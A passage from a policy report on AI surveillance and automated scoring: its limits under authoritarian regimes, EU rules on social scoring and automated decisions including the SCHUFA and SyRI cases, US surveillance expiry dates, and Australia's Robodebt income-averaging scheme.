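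Real opponents are rare, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. The article gives the example of software that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, who would make up about 99 per cent of the police's list. If a stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 1,000 but found only 70 of the threats, the police would have far less work, but 30 opponents would go unnoticed.

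Frightened people produce misleading data because they use code words, leave their phones at home and praise the government in public. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that measured this problem in Chinese censorship. The study found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, that its accuracy fell furthest during crises, and that extra data did not easily fix the problem.

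Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local governments have a reason to hide incidents when Beijing demands stability and to exaggerate them when it demands vigilance. Companies selling the software play down its errors. Since March 2022, China has also required large internet platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion and to update the filing when the algorithms change. A threshold can thus become something officials argue over. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the result "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls around sensitive dates and then abruptly loosen them after a backlash.

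Their main example, the pandemic health codes, only partly fits the argument, because the codes mostly followed fixed rules and the officials who turned bank depositors' codes red made no statistical mistake.

The argument about false alarms also depends on errors causing problems for the government, which happens if innocent people complain and others listen. If complaining is dangerous, or the people affected are a minority with few allies, police may be able to tolerate 10,000 mistakes. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities in Xinjiang have used biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores against the Uyghur population. Fear of false alarms does not seem to have restrained them much.

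Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when police already have a suspect or a photograph on file. Police looking at pictures of a past protest are much closer to that situation than to predicting a future one. Their article is therefore compatible with the results of Beraja and colleagues, because software that is bad at predicting dissidents can still frighten people who know it might recognise them.

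### Officers who might refuse

Governments have always needed people to break up protests, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let a march of about 70,000 people pass. In Romania that December, the army changed sides and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. Some writers fear that automation will prevent regimes from ending this way. A ruler whose machines could find and punish opponents would no longer need an army's consent. Sania, Ziosi and Barez describe how surveillance has come to require dramatically less labour, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that AI could help regimes suppress dissent by "automating violence".

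A milder version of the argument applies even without robots. Breaking up a rally might take a thousand officers on one afternoon, and each can see whether the others are obeying. Arresting fifty identified organisers at home over the next month might take a few dozen officers, who would have little chance to refuse together. The fall in police hiring after purchases of facial recognition is consistent with this version, though the researchers did not study whether officers obeyed orders.

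Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that enforcement still depends on people, because somebody has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. Chinese surveillance also employs a great many people. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists officers who patrol neighbourhoods, monitor local opinion and watch people who have taken part in protests.

Iran's experience supports the reply. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but women kept defying it, and in January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. If the government brought in foreign fighters, it may well have doubted its own forces.

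The reply is convincing about arrests and shootings but weaker about penalties that a database can apply. A website can block someone from buying a train ticket without any officer's agreement, and the guards in Zhengzhou never had to decide whether to punish the depositors. Automation can therefore take away people's chance to refuse an order long before it can replace the police.

### Whether surveillance keeps regimes in power

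Recent studies measure how people behave under surveillance, not how long a regime lasts. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan used two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant, but the effect faded as they got used to it, and reinforcing the surveillance did not restore it. A self-entrenching system should show the opposite pattern. But the study covers everyday compliance, and people who have gone back to breaking minor rules may still be afraid to protest.

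Fading would make sense if much of the effect came from exaggerated beliefs about the technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that security agencies often overstate what their systems can do. On this reading, the cameras that Beraja and colleagues studied deterred protest partly because people overestimated them. That fear would weaken as people learned the cameras' limits, although the software may improve until the fear is justified.

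Surveys disagree about how much people resent being watched. In an experiment with students in two regions of China, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance damaged the regime's legitimacy less than surveillance by people, because nobody intrudes in person, and that both kinds deterred political participation. That would help a government add cameras without provoking much anger, though Zhan and Chen (2025) suggest that technology that goes too far may provoke resistance.

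Incidents of public dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising as surveillance has spread, according to Carrozza and colleagues, who add that surveillance may still be preventing other protests. This is consistent with the work of Beraja and colleagues, who estimate how many protests surveillance prevented. Unpaid wages and land seizures can increase the number of protests even while cameras keep it lower than it would otherwise be.

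No study yet compares how long similar regimes last with and without AI surveillance. This would be difficult because governments buy the technology when they already feel threatened, and police have used it widely for only about a decade. Protest counts are a poor substitute, since a regime can also fall to a coup, a lost war or a quarrel among its leaders. Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, describe the existing theory as scattered. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a May 2025 report from Oxford, take no position on whether machine learning has been a central cause of the worldwide turn towards authoritarian politics.

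The equipment may also outlast the government that bought it. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a facial recognition network is connected to a national identity database, removing it is politically and logistically difficult for the next government. That government would inherit cameras that were already paid for and police who had reorganised their work around them, and it might face protests of its own.

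## European Union law on social scoring and automated decisions

The European Union banned social scoring by AI before any European government had tried to score its citizens across the whole of their lives. Arthur's model supports acting early, because small interventions work only while a contest is still open. A ban is also easier at that stage, because no office has written the score into its procedures and no company depends on selling it. But legislators must then describe a system they have not seen. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, change has become expensive.

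The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring, and regulates others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost every kind of personal data and limits decisions that computers make alone. So far, the GDPR has had much more effect on actual scores than the AI Act.

### What the ban covers

The Commission's draft of April 2021 covered only public authorities that scored people's trustworthiness. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, notes that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both extended it to private companies. The final text, Article 5(1)(c), applies only if a system meets every one of its conditions. The European Commission explained how it reads them in guidelines of 4 February 2025:

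| Condition | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Selling, introducing or using one counts, even if a person also assesses the case, provided that the AI's score matters enough |
| Evaluation over a period of time | More than a single rating based on one specific setting |
| Social behaviour or personal traits | Almost anything people do, such as volunteering, paying debts or obeying traffic rules, and facts about them such as income, health or address |
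| Worse treatment because of the score | Treatment in a setting unrelated to the data, or treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour |

Under the ban on social scoring, the score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and the organisation using it need not have produced it. Worse treatment counts even if it causes no harm, so singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection is enough. A supplier can also break the ban by selling a system capable of such treatment, even if no score has hurt anybody yet.

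In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality uses AI to score how trustworthy its residents are. The score takes account of late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day, late local taxes and too little volunteering. Residents with low scores lose public benefits or come under closer surveillance. The Commission considers this illegal because the penalties are out of proportion to the behaviour. In another example, a tax office uses AI to choose returns for inspection, partly on the basis of unrelated data such as taxpayers' social habits or internet connections.

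The condition about unrelated settings is the most directly relevant to entrenchment. American credit files and the Chinese court list both had more effect as more institutions acted on them. A rule that keeps a score within the setting its data came from limits how many institutions can use it.

Rewards can also break the ban on social scoring, because a benefit for some people means worse treatment for the rest. But the Commission allows an online shop to give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, since everyone else keeps the standard returns process. By the same reasoning, a city could probably give volunteers a discount on bus fares, but could not require people to volunteer to get a bus pass.

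The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine offenders up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Leung (2026)). The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €140 million. Each member state decides whether its authorities may fine public bodies, so a city that scored its residents might be ordered to stop but not fined. During an inspection, the organisation has to show that its scoring is lawful, and a resident who complains does not have to prove that it is unlawful. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, makes the final decision on what the ban means, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

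### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It allows such decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a national or EU law authorises it and contains safeguards. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human look at the case, to give their own view and to contest the result. Article 22 applies whether or not the system uses AI, so it can cover a fixed rule in a spreadsheet.

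Credit scores exposed a gap in this protection, because one company calculates the score and another uses it. A lender in Germany turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

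The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did, denied having made a decision. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in general, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

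Suppose 200 of a bank's loan applicants score below its cut-off. If staff review those 200 applications and refuse 198, the score has in effect determined the outcome, and under the ruling SCHUFA needs one of the three legal grounds. If they approve 60 after checking payslips and savings, the bank can plausibly say it made the decisions itself. The Court did not set a percentage. A bank could try to get round the ruling by having an employee approve each refusal without reading the file.

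A credit score becomes more powerful as more lenders rely on it, but under C-634/21 that reliance also brings the scoring company under Article 22, so the ruling works against increasing returns. Article 22 does not cover an agency if lenders give its scores little weight. The Court left German judges to decide whether a German law on scoring provided the necessary authorisation, but made clear that it had doubts.

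### Insolvency records and explanations

On the same day, the Court decided two other cases about SCHUFA, C-26/22 and C-64/22. German courts had released the two applicants from their remaining debts after insolvency, one in December 2020 and the other in March 2021. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a release for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years, following its industry's code of conduct. Lenders could therefore hold the first applicant's insolvency against that person until about December 2023, about two and a half years after it had left the public register.

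The judges held that a private agency may not keep a record of a person's release from debt for longer than the public register does. The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, but a negative entry can prevent them from renting a flat or getting a loan. A person can also demand that the agency delete data it no longer has a right to hold. SCHUFA had already cut its retention period to six months in the spring of 2023, while the cases were pending. Unlike the American limit on old records, which Congress set as a fixed number of years, the European limit follows the public register, so it would shorten if German legislators shortened the public period.

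Case C-203/22, which the Court decided on 27 February 2025, concerned explanations of automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found them insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

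The Court held that the customer must learn which of their data the company used and how, in a form they can understand. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. For example, a company could tell someone who scored 58 and needed 60 that one fewer late payment would have raised their score to 62. This is more useful than telling them that the score was based on their payment history and address, because they can check the late payment and dispute it if it is wrong. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

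The three rulings make it easier for people to challenge how they are scored, which Hirschman calls voice. Leaving the system, which he calls exit, is no easier, because a German or an Austrian without a credit record still has trouble getting a phone contract.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, from the Dutch for "system risk indication", was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour rules. Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2014. Agencies that wanted to investigate a neighbourhood asked the social affairs ministry to run SyRI there. A separate body replaced people's names with codes and combined up to 17 categories of government data, such as records of work, housing, debts, education and benefits. It then compared the result with a risk model. If someone's records fitted the model, the ministry recovered their name, and its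 analysts could send a risk report to the agencies. The law did not require the government to tell the person.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting benefit fraud is important and that the government may use new technology for it. The court also held that a state using such technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against the intrusion into private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

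The SyRI law failed this test mainly because of its secrecy. The government had published neither the risk model nor its indicators, so people could not check a report about themselves or defend themselves against it. The claimants believed that SyRI learned patterns from data, the state said that it used simple rules, and the court found that it could not tell who was right. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, where a poor or immigrant family might attract suspicion just for living there. No independent body checked beforehand whether combining so much data was necessary.

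The court declared the SyRI provisions invalid, and the government stopped using the system without appealing. The reversal was complete and did not depend on whether SyRI was AI. It was also fairly easy, because SyRI had covered only a few neighbourhoods in its six years and no agency relied on it for its daily work. In 2024 the Dutch parliament still passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

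Poland abandoned a system for sorting unemployed people into categories after it was found unconstitutional. The Commission's guidelines use a similar system as an example of what the AI Act now forbids.

### Four systems under Article 5

Whether Article 5 would stop the systems in China, Russia and the United States depends largely on the act's definition of AI. An AI system, in the act, works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules that people have written. The Commission published separate guidelines on the definition in February 2025, as Inside Privacy notes. If each system operated in an EU country, the results would probably be these:

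| System | AI as the act defines it | Evaluates people over time | Unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table like Meritown's | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese court list | No | Doubtful | In part | No |
| American-style credit score | Depends on the model | Yes | Not for loans | Not for loans |
| Russian draft register | No | No | Yes | No |

Meritown's scheme closely resembles the Commission's example of an illegal municipal scheme, which also covers rubbish and volunteering. It falls outside the ban because officials wrote its 389 rules and clerks enter the points. Doubling the number of rules would not change that. The city would break the ban if it bought software that learned from past records which residents were untrustworthy, and then had the police monitor them. Other European law would still restrict some of the scheme's penalties. Article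 22 would probably apply if a grade automatically denied a teacher a promotion, and lowering a resident's grade for petitioning would conflict with the right to free expression.

The EU ban on social scoring would not cover the court list, for several reasons. The list matches identity numbers, which is not AI, and it records a single finding by a judge instead of evaluating conduct over time. The travel ban also enforces a lawful duty to pay. Joint punishment that denies a debtor an unrelated permit is the kind of treatment the EU ban is meant to prevent, and it would be allowed only because it does not use AI. European states have milder lists of their own. German courts keep a public register of people who failed to meet their duties in debt enforcement, which lenders and landlords can consult, and normally delete an entry after three years.

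A credit score is the hardest to classify. Many scores come from a regression, and the Commission leaves some established uses of regression outside its definition of AI, but it is unclear whether credit scoring is among them. Even if a score counts as AI, the Commission's guidelines allow lenders to use it when it is based on income, spending and debts and complies with consumer law. Such a score uses information related to lending, so it is legal even if it is hard to live without one. The EU's revised consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, also bar lenders from using social network data to assess borrowers.

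An employer's use of the same score would be harder to defend legally, since late card payments have little obvious connection with most jobs. The American practice might technically fall outside the ban, because employers there receive a report without the score. A European employer who used AI to turn such a report into a label such as "unreliable" would take a considerable legal risk.

The Russian draft register checks dates and records, so it is not AI and does not evaluate behaviour over time. It enforces a duty that the law already imposes, although its driving ban is unrelated to military service. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not apply to national security. The register is therefore the least covered by these two laws of the four systems, although it is the one that can keep a person inside a country.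 A European conscript would have to rely on the national constitution and on the Convention's protection of the freedom to leave one's country.

### Too narrow or too vague

Critics who find the ban too narrow can point to this comparison, because a government can avoid the ban by running a points system without machine learning. Human Rights Watch complained in 2021 that the draft did too little to protect people on benefits from automated scoring. The guidelines also let the police score people using data from several parts of their lives if the data are relevant to crime and the treatment is proportionate. They allow decisions about refugees' resettlement to take account of their behaviour in a camp. People in a camp have few ways to avoid observation or to complain, so this exception seems to expose the people who most need protection.

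The ban also does not depend on whether people can leave a system or suffer for objecting to it. A score that punished customers for complaining could be legal if the penalty stayed in the same setting and a court considered it proportionate.

Defenders of the ban reply that other laws cover the scoring it leaves out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that scoring below the ban's high threshold may still fall under GDPR rules on profiling and automated decisions. The SyRI case gives this reply some support, because a court stopped the system without any AI law. Defenders can also argue that a ban on every points table would include some that few people object to. In Germany, for example, drivers who collect eight penalty points for traffic offences lose their licence, and the points expire after two and a half to ten years.

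A ban on social scoring without the AI condition could still exempt driving penalty points. The points concern driving, the penalty is losing the right to drive, and it follows repeated offences, so they pass the tests of context and proportion. Those tests can distinguish a licence scheme from a Meritown, whatever software either one uses. The AI condition seems to be there because the act regulates AI products, and it contributes less to the ban's purpose than any other part.

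Other legal scholars find the ban too vague. "Social behaviour" covers nearly everything people do. Any ranking leaves those at the bottom worse off, so almost any score leads to unfavourable treatment of somebody. Whether two settings are related is a matter of degree, since a company's borrowing history may well help predict whether it will finish a public contract. The act also protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, which sounds circular because the act is supposed to settle what is lawful. The Commission repeatedly says that the answer depends on the individual case. Some of these scholars would prefer published lists of permitted data and penalties, as China has had since 2021, because an agency can check a list in advance.

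Lists are clearer, though China's list does not bind the national leadership. Courts also routinely apply loose standards, such as reasonable care in accident cases, and these become clearer as judgments accumulate. Some of the vagueness may be useful, because the operator has to justify its scoring, so a city unsure whether two settings are related has a reason to keep them separate.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for stopping a system early, because judgments take years. SyRI had a legal basis for more than five years before the court in The Hague struck it down. SCHUFA's practice of storing insolvency data for three years was established long before the Court of Justice ruled on it. If a new scoring system spread quickly among lenders and landlords, many of them would have rebuilt their procedures around it by the time judges decided whether it was social scoring.

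### Enforcement so far

Most of the penalties for scoring in Europe have come from older laws. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records, and the company had not properly explained the refusals when the applicants asked. Italy's authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo there, €2.6 million in 2021 and another €5 million in 2024. In the earlier case, the company had scored its riders and given those with high scores first choice of shifts, without giving riders an adequate way to get a human review.

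In December 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled under anti-discrimination law that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders discriminated against strikers. The ranking was based partly on reliability. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours before, and then got a worse choice of shifts. Deliveroo had no rule against striking, but the court found that treating every absence alike was enough to penalise it. The case suggests that a penalty for dissent can arise by accident, and that courts can recognise one without a special law on scoring.

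The ban on social scoring seems to have no comparable enforcement record yet. Fines have been possible only since August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. A lack of fines does not show whether the ban works. Companies may have dropped plans on legal advice without anyone outside knowing, but no European government was close to building a general citizen score when the ban took effect.

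### What the Digital Omnibus changed

European legislators can weaken these protections as well as add to them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council split off the part on AI and passed it quickly. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

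The amendments left the social scoring ban intact. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to them, reports that they rolled back no rule already in force. The amendments also added two bans to Article 5, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026)).

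The larger change applies to scoring that is legal but "high-risk", such as AI that judges creditworthiness, selects job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Its makers and users will have to control risks, check data quality and provide for human oversight. These duties have been delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay includes credit assessment.

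Companies asked for more time partly because the technical standards were not ready, which is a fair reason. But the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The delay therefore probably gives companies 16 more months to introduce systems that will be exempt from most of the rules. This favours whatever lenders and employers install first, which encourages entrenchment.

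The other part of the package would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. At present a company can automate a decision when a contract requires it, but regulators have not considered automation necessary if an employee could reasonably have decided instead. The Commission proposed to allow such decisions whether or not a person could have made them. A bank could then refuse a loan by computer even if it had staff to read the application, although the applicant could still demand a human review.

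The change met resistance among the member states. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found that a compromise text circulating in the Council had apparently removed it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The member states also refused to narrow the definition of personal data, a change that could have taken some scoring data out of the GDPR (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

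The Commission's proposal on Article 22 remains formally part of the negotiations until the Commission, the Council and Parliament agree on a text. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported on 23 November that their three-way talks had not begun. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hoped that Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of Parliament on digital policy, expected Parliament to take longer.

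## Expiry dates, court orders and opt-outs in the United States, Australia and India

European law mostly tries to stop a scoring system before anyone depends on it. When that fails, a government needs a way to undo a system that is already running. Legislators can write an expiry date into the law, so that the power ends unless they renew it. A court can order the operator to stop and sometimes to pay people back. An opt-out lets people leave the system but doesn't undo it. The United States, Australia and India have each used one of these methods for a long time.

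### A power that Congress renewed eight times

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 215 let the FBI obtain secret court orders for "any tangible thing" it wanted for a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. The older law had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and had required specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. Legislators had doubts about the wider power and set it to expire at the end of 2005.

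Section 215 let an agency build a database that nobody with a telephone could stay out of, though it did not score people or punish them automatically. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), written for Congress's research service, lists eight extensions of Section 215's expiry date over nearly two decades. Four lasted three months or less, which suggests that Congress often used the deadline to put off a decision.

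From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 to collect the records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths but not the conversations. Congress renewed the power four times between then and June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. An expiry date is a weak check on a secret programme, and the public could not debate bulk collection at any of those renewals because people did not know it was happening.

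The next deadline, on 1 June 2015, had much more effect. Congress let the power lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection by requiring each request to name a specific person, account, address or device. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline the programme might have survived intact. That is plausible, although the change also took two years of public anger. By then the NSA had been collecting the records under Section 215 for nine years.

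Under the narrower programme, if Alice had called Bob and Bob had called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could also bring in the record of Bob's call to Charles. In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years of records. It stopped using the programme early in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

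In March 2020 the House voted to renew Section 215 for three more years without allowing floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Senate passed a different version in May and the House asked for talks, but nothing further happened, so the power lapsed without either chamber voting to end it. The NSA had already abandoned its best-known use of the power, which made letting it go relatively easy.

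The law returned to its wording of 25 October 2001, except for investigations that had begun before the expiry date. In a letter to two senators, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) confirmed that the FBI was still obtaining orders under the old rules for such investigations, in what it called a limited number of cases. The FBI can use the wider power in an investigation opened on 14 March 2020 for as long as it lasts, but not in one opened on 16 March. The Department complained of "critical gaps" in new cases, but it also listed grand jury subpoenas and other tools that might obtain some of the same records.

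### Section 702 runs on after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, so the agencies do not need an order for each target. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, June 2026) reported that the government credits Section 702 with more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

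Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, in January 2018 and in April 2024. The 2024 renewal ran out in April 2026, and Congress extended the law by ten days and then by another 45. The House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). Another extension failed in June with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the law was automatically repealed on 12 June.

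EPIC, a privacy group, blames the failure on Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, points to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence office, after which Democratic support collapsed. Both explanations may be true, since a dispute about warrants had delayed renewal for months and the appointment gave Democrats a reason to stop cooperating.

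The collection continues despite the repeal because the special court approved another year of it in March 2026, and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over the messages, and the court can still punish those that refuse. After that date, agencies will generally have to show a judge probable cause for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

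In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the law before the new Democratic majorities took their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms and wanted a warrant requirement. By 20 November Congress had not renewed the law, and no agency had yet been forced to stop collecting.

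The nine months between the repeal and the end of collection weaken the deadline. A legislator could let the law lapse in June without fearing that an attack in July would be blamed on the vote. The delay also gives supporters time to restore the law before anyone has worked without it.

### Does an expiry date force a decision?

The case for expiry dates is that a law without one stays in force when the legislature does nothing. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) compares Section 702 with the resolutions that authorised American military force in 2001 and 2002, neither of which had an expiry date. Presidents have cited the 2001 resolution nearly forty times, for operations in countries as far apart as Niger and Yemen. In 2021 the House voted by 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 Iraq resolution, but the Senate never voted on the repeal, so the resolution stayed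 in force. If it had been due to expire that year, it would have lapsed without a Senate vote.

An expiry date also weakens the president's veto. Congress normally needs two-thirds of each chamber to limit a power that the president wants to keep. The 2018 and 2024 renewals of Section 702 added some privacy protections and passed with majorities of 61 to 66 per cent, slightly too small to override a veto. But a president who vetoed a renewal would have lost the power altogether. Pierson observed that most constitutions favour existing arrangements, and an expiry date is one of the few devices that reverse this.

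Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates, contrary to their supporters' intentions, help harsh laws pass and then fail to remove them. A legislator who would refuse a harsh permanent law may accept a temporary one. When the date arrives, the threat has usually not gone away and the president presses for renewal, so the law continues. The first twelve years of Section 215 fit this description well.

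British experience supports Berman too. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* examines how Parliament renewed its counter-terrorism powers. Four members of the House of Lords, including the minister who had proposed the renewal, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control orders of 2005. A committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year extension of another set of restrictions on suspects, and one member complained that nobody had told them how well the measures had worked. The full House of Commons then approved that extension without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

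Procedure may explain part of the difference. Congress renews a law by passing a new one, which members can amend, so critics can demand changes in return for their votes. British ministers usually renew a power by an order that Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) also warn that an expiry date can make legislators less careful when they first pass a law, because they trust a later review that turns out to be perfunctory.

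An expiry date forces supporters of a power to act, but they can renew it with very little thought. It has led to real changes when a scandal had already made the power unpopular, as in 2015, or when the president's critics no longer trusted the people using it, as in 2026. Lauenroth accepts that leaks and abuses usually start the debate, but argues that a coming deadline makes people take it seriously. The number of Lawfare articles with "Section 702" in the title rose from five in 2018, just after a renewal, to 27 in 2023, just before the next. An expiry date is easy to write into a law, so it seems worth having even though it often fails. But legislators should not accept a harsher law in exchange for one.

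### Robodebt's average fortnight

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, using fixed arithmetic rather than machine learning. The Department of Human Services began piloting it in 2015 and expanded it over several budgets to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave the department only annual income. When those records did not match the department's own, it wrote to the recipient to ask for an explanation. If the recipient did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old, the computer divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

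Suppose, with simplified rates, that the full benefit is $530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then spends 13 fortnights without work and claims the full benefit. The student earns $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight.

| Over the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the average implied |
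|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $530 | $180 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,890 | $2,340 |
| Benefit received | $6,890 | $6,890 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,550 |

The student followed every rule but has a false debt of $4,550. The department often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to $5,005. Someone who earned $800 every fortnight would have no false debt, because the average would match their actual earnings. The method therefore worked for people with steady wages but failed for casual workers, students and people between jobs, who are most likely to need the benefit for part of a year.

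Averaging could also produce a false debt for someone who claimed all year and reported every dollar. If the same student had kept claiming for all 26 fortnights, their benefit would have fallen to zero while they worked, and they would have received the same $6,890. Under averaging, their entitlement would be only $180 in each of the 26 fortnights, or $4,680, leaving a false debt of $2,210.

The later royal commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, criticised the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. In extracts published by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia, the commission criticised internal legal advice that treated an averaged debt as proof that the recipient had failed to report income. It called this "an extraordinary assumption", because a penalty requires evidence that the person broke a rule.

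### Five years of warnings

Ignoring the letter did not help, because it led straight to averaging. Giving up benefits did not help either, since the department pursued people who had stopped claiming years before. It could pass a debt to private collectors or take the person's tax refund.

Objections had little effect for a long time. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, doubted as early as 2014 that averaging was legal. In 2015 the Department of Human Services itself suggested that the proposal needed new legislation, but this caveat was gone by the time ministers approved the proposal. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why. Morrison completely rejected the finding, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he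 misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

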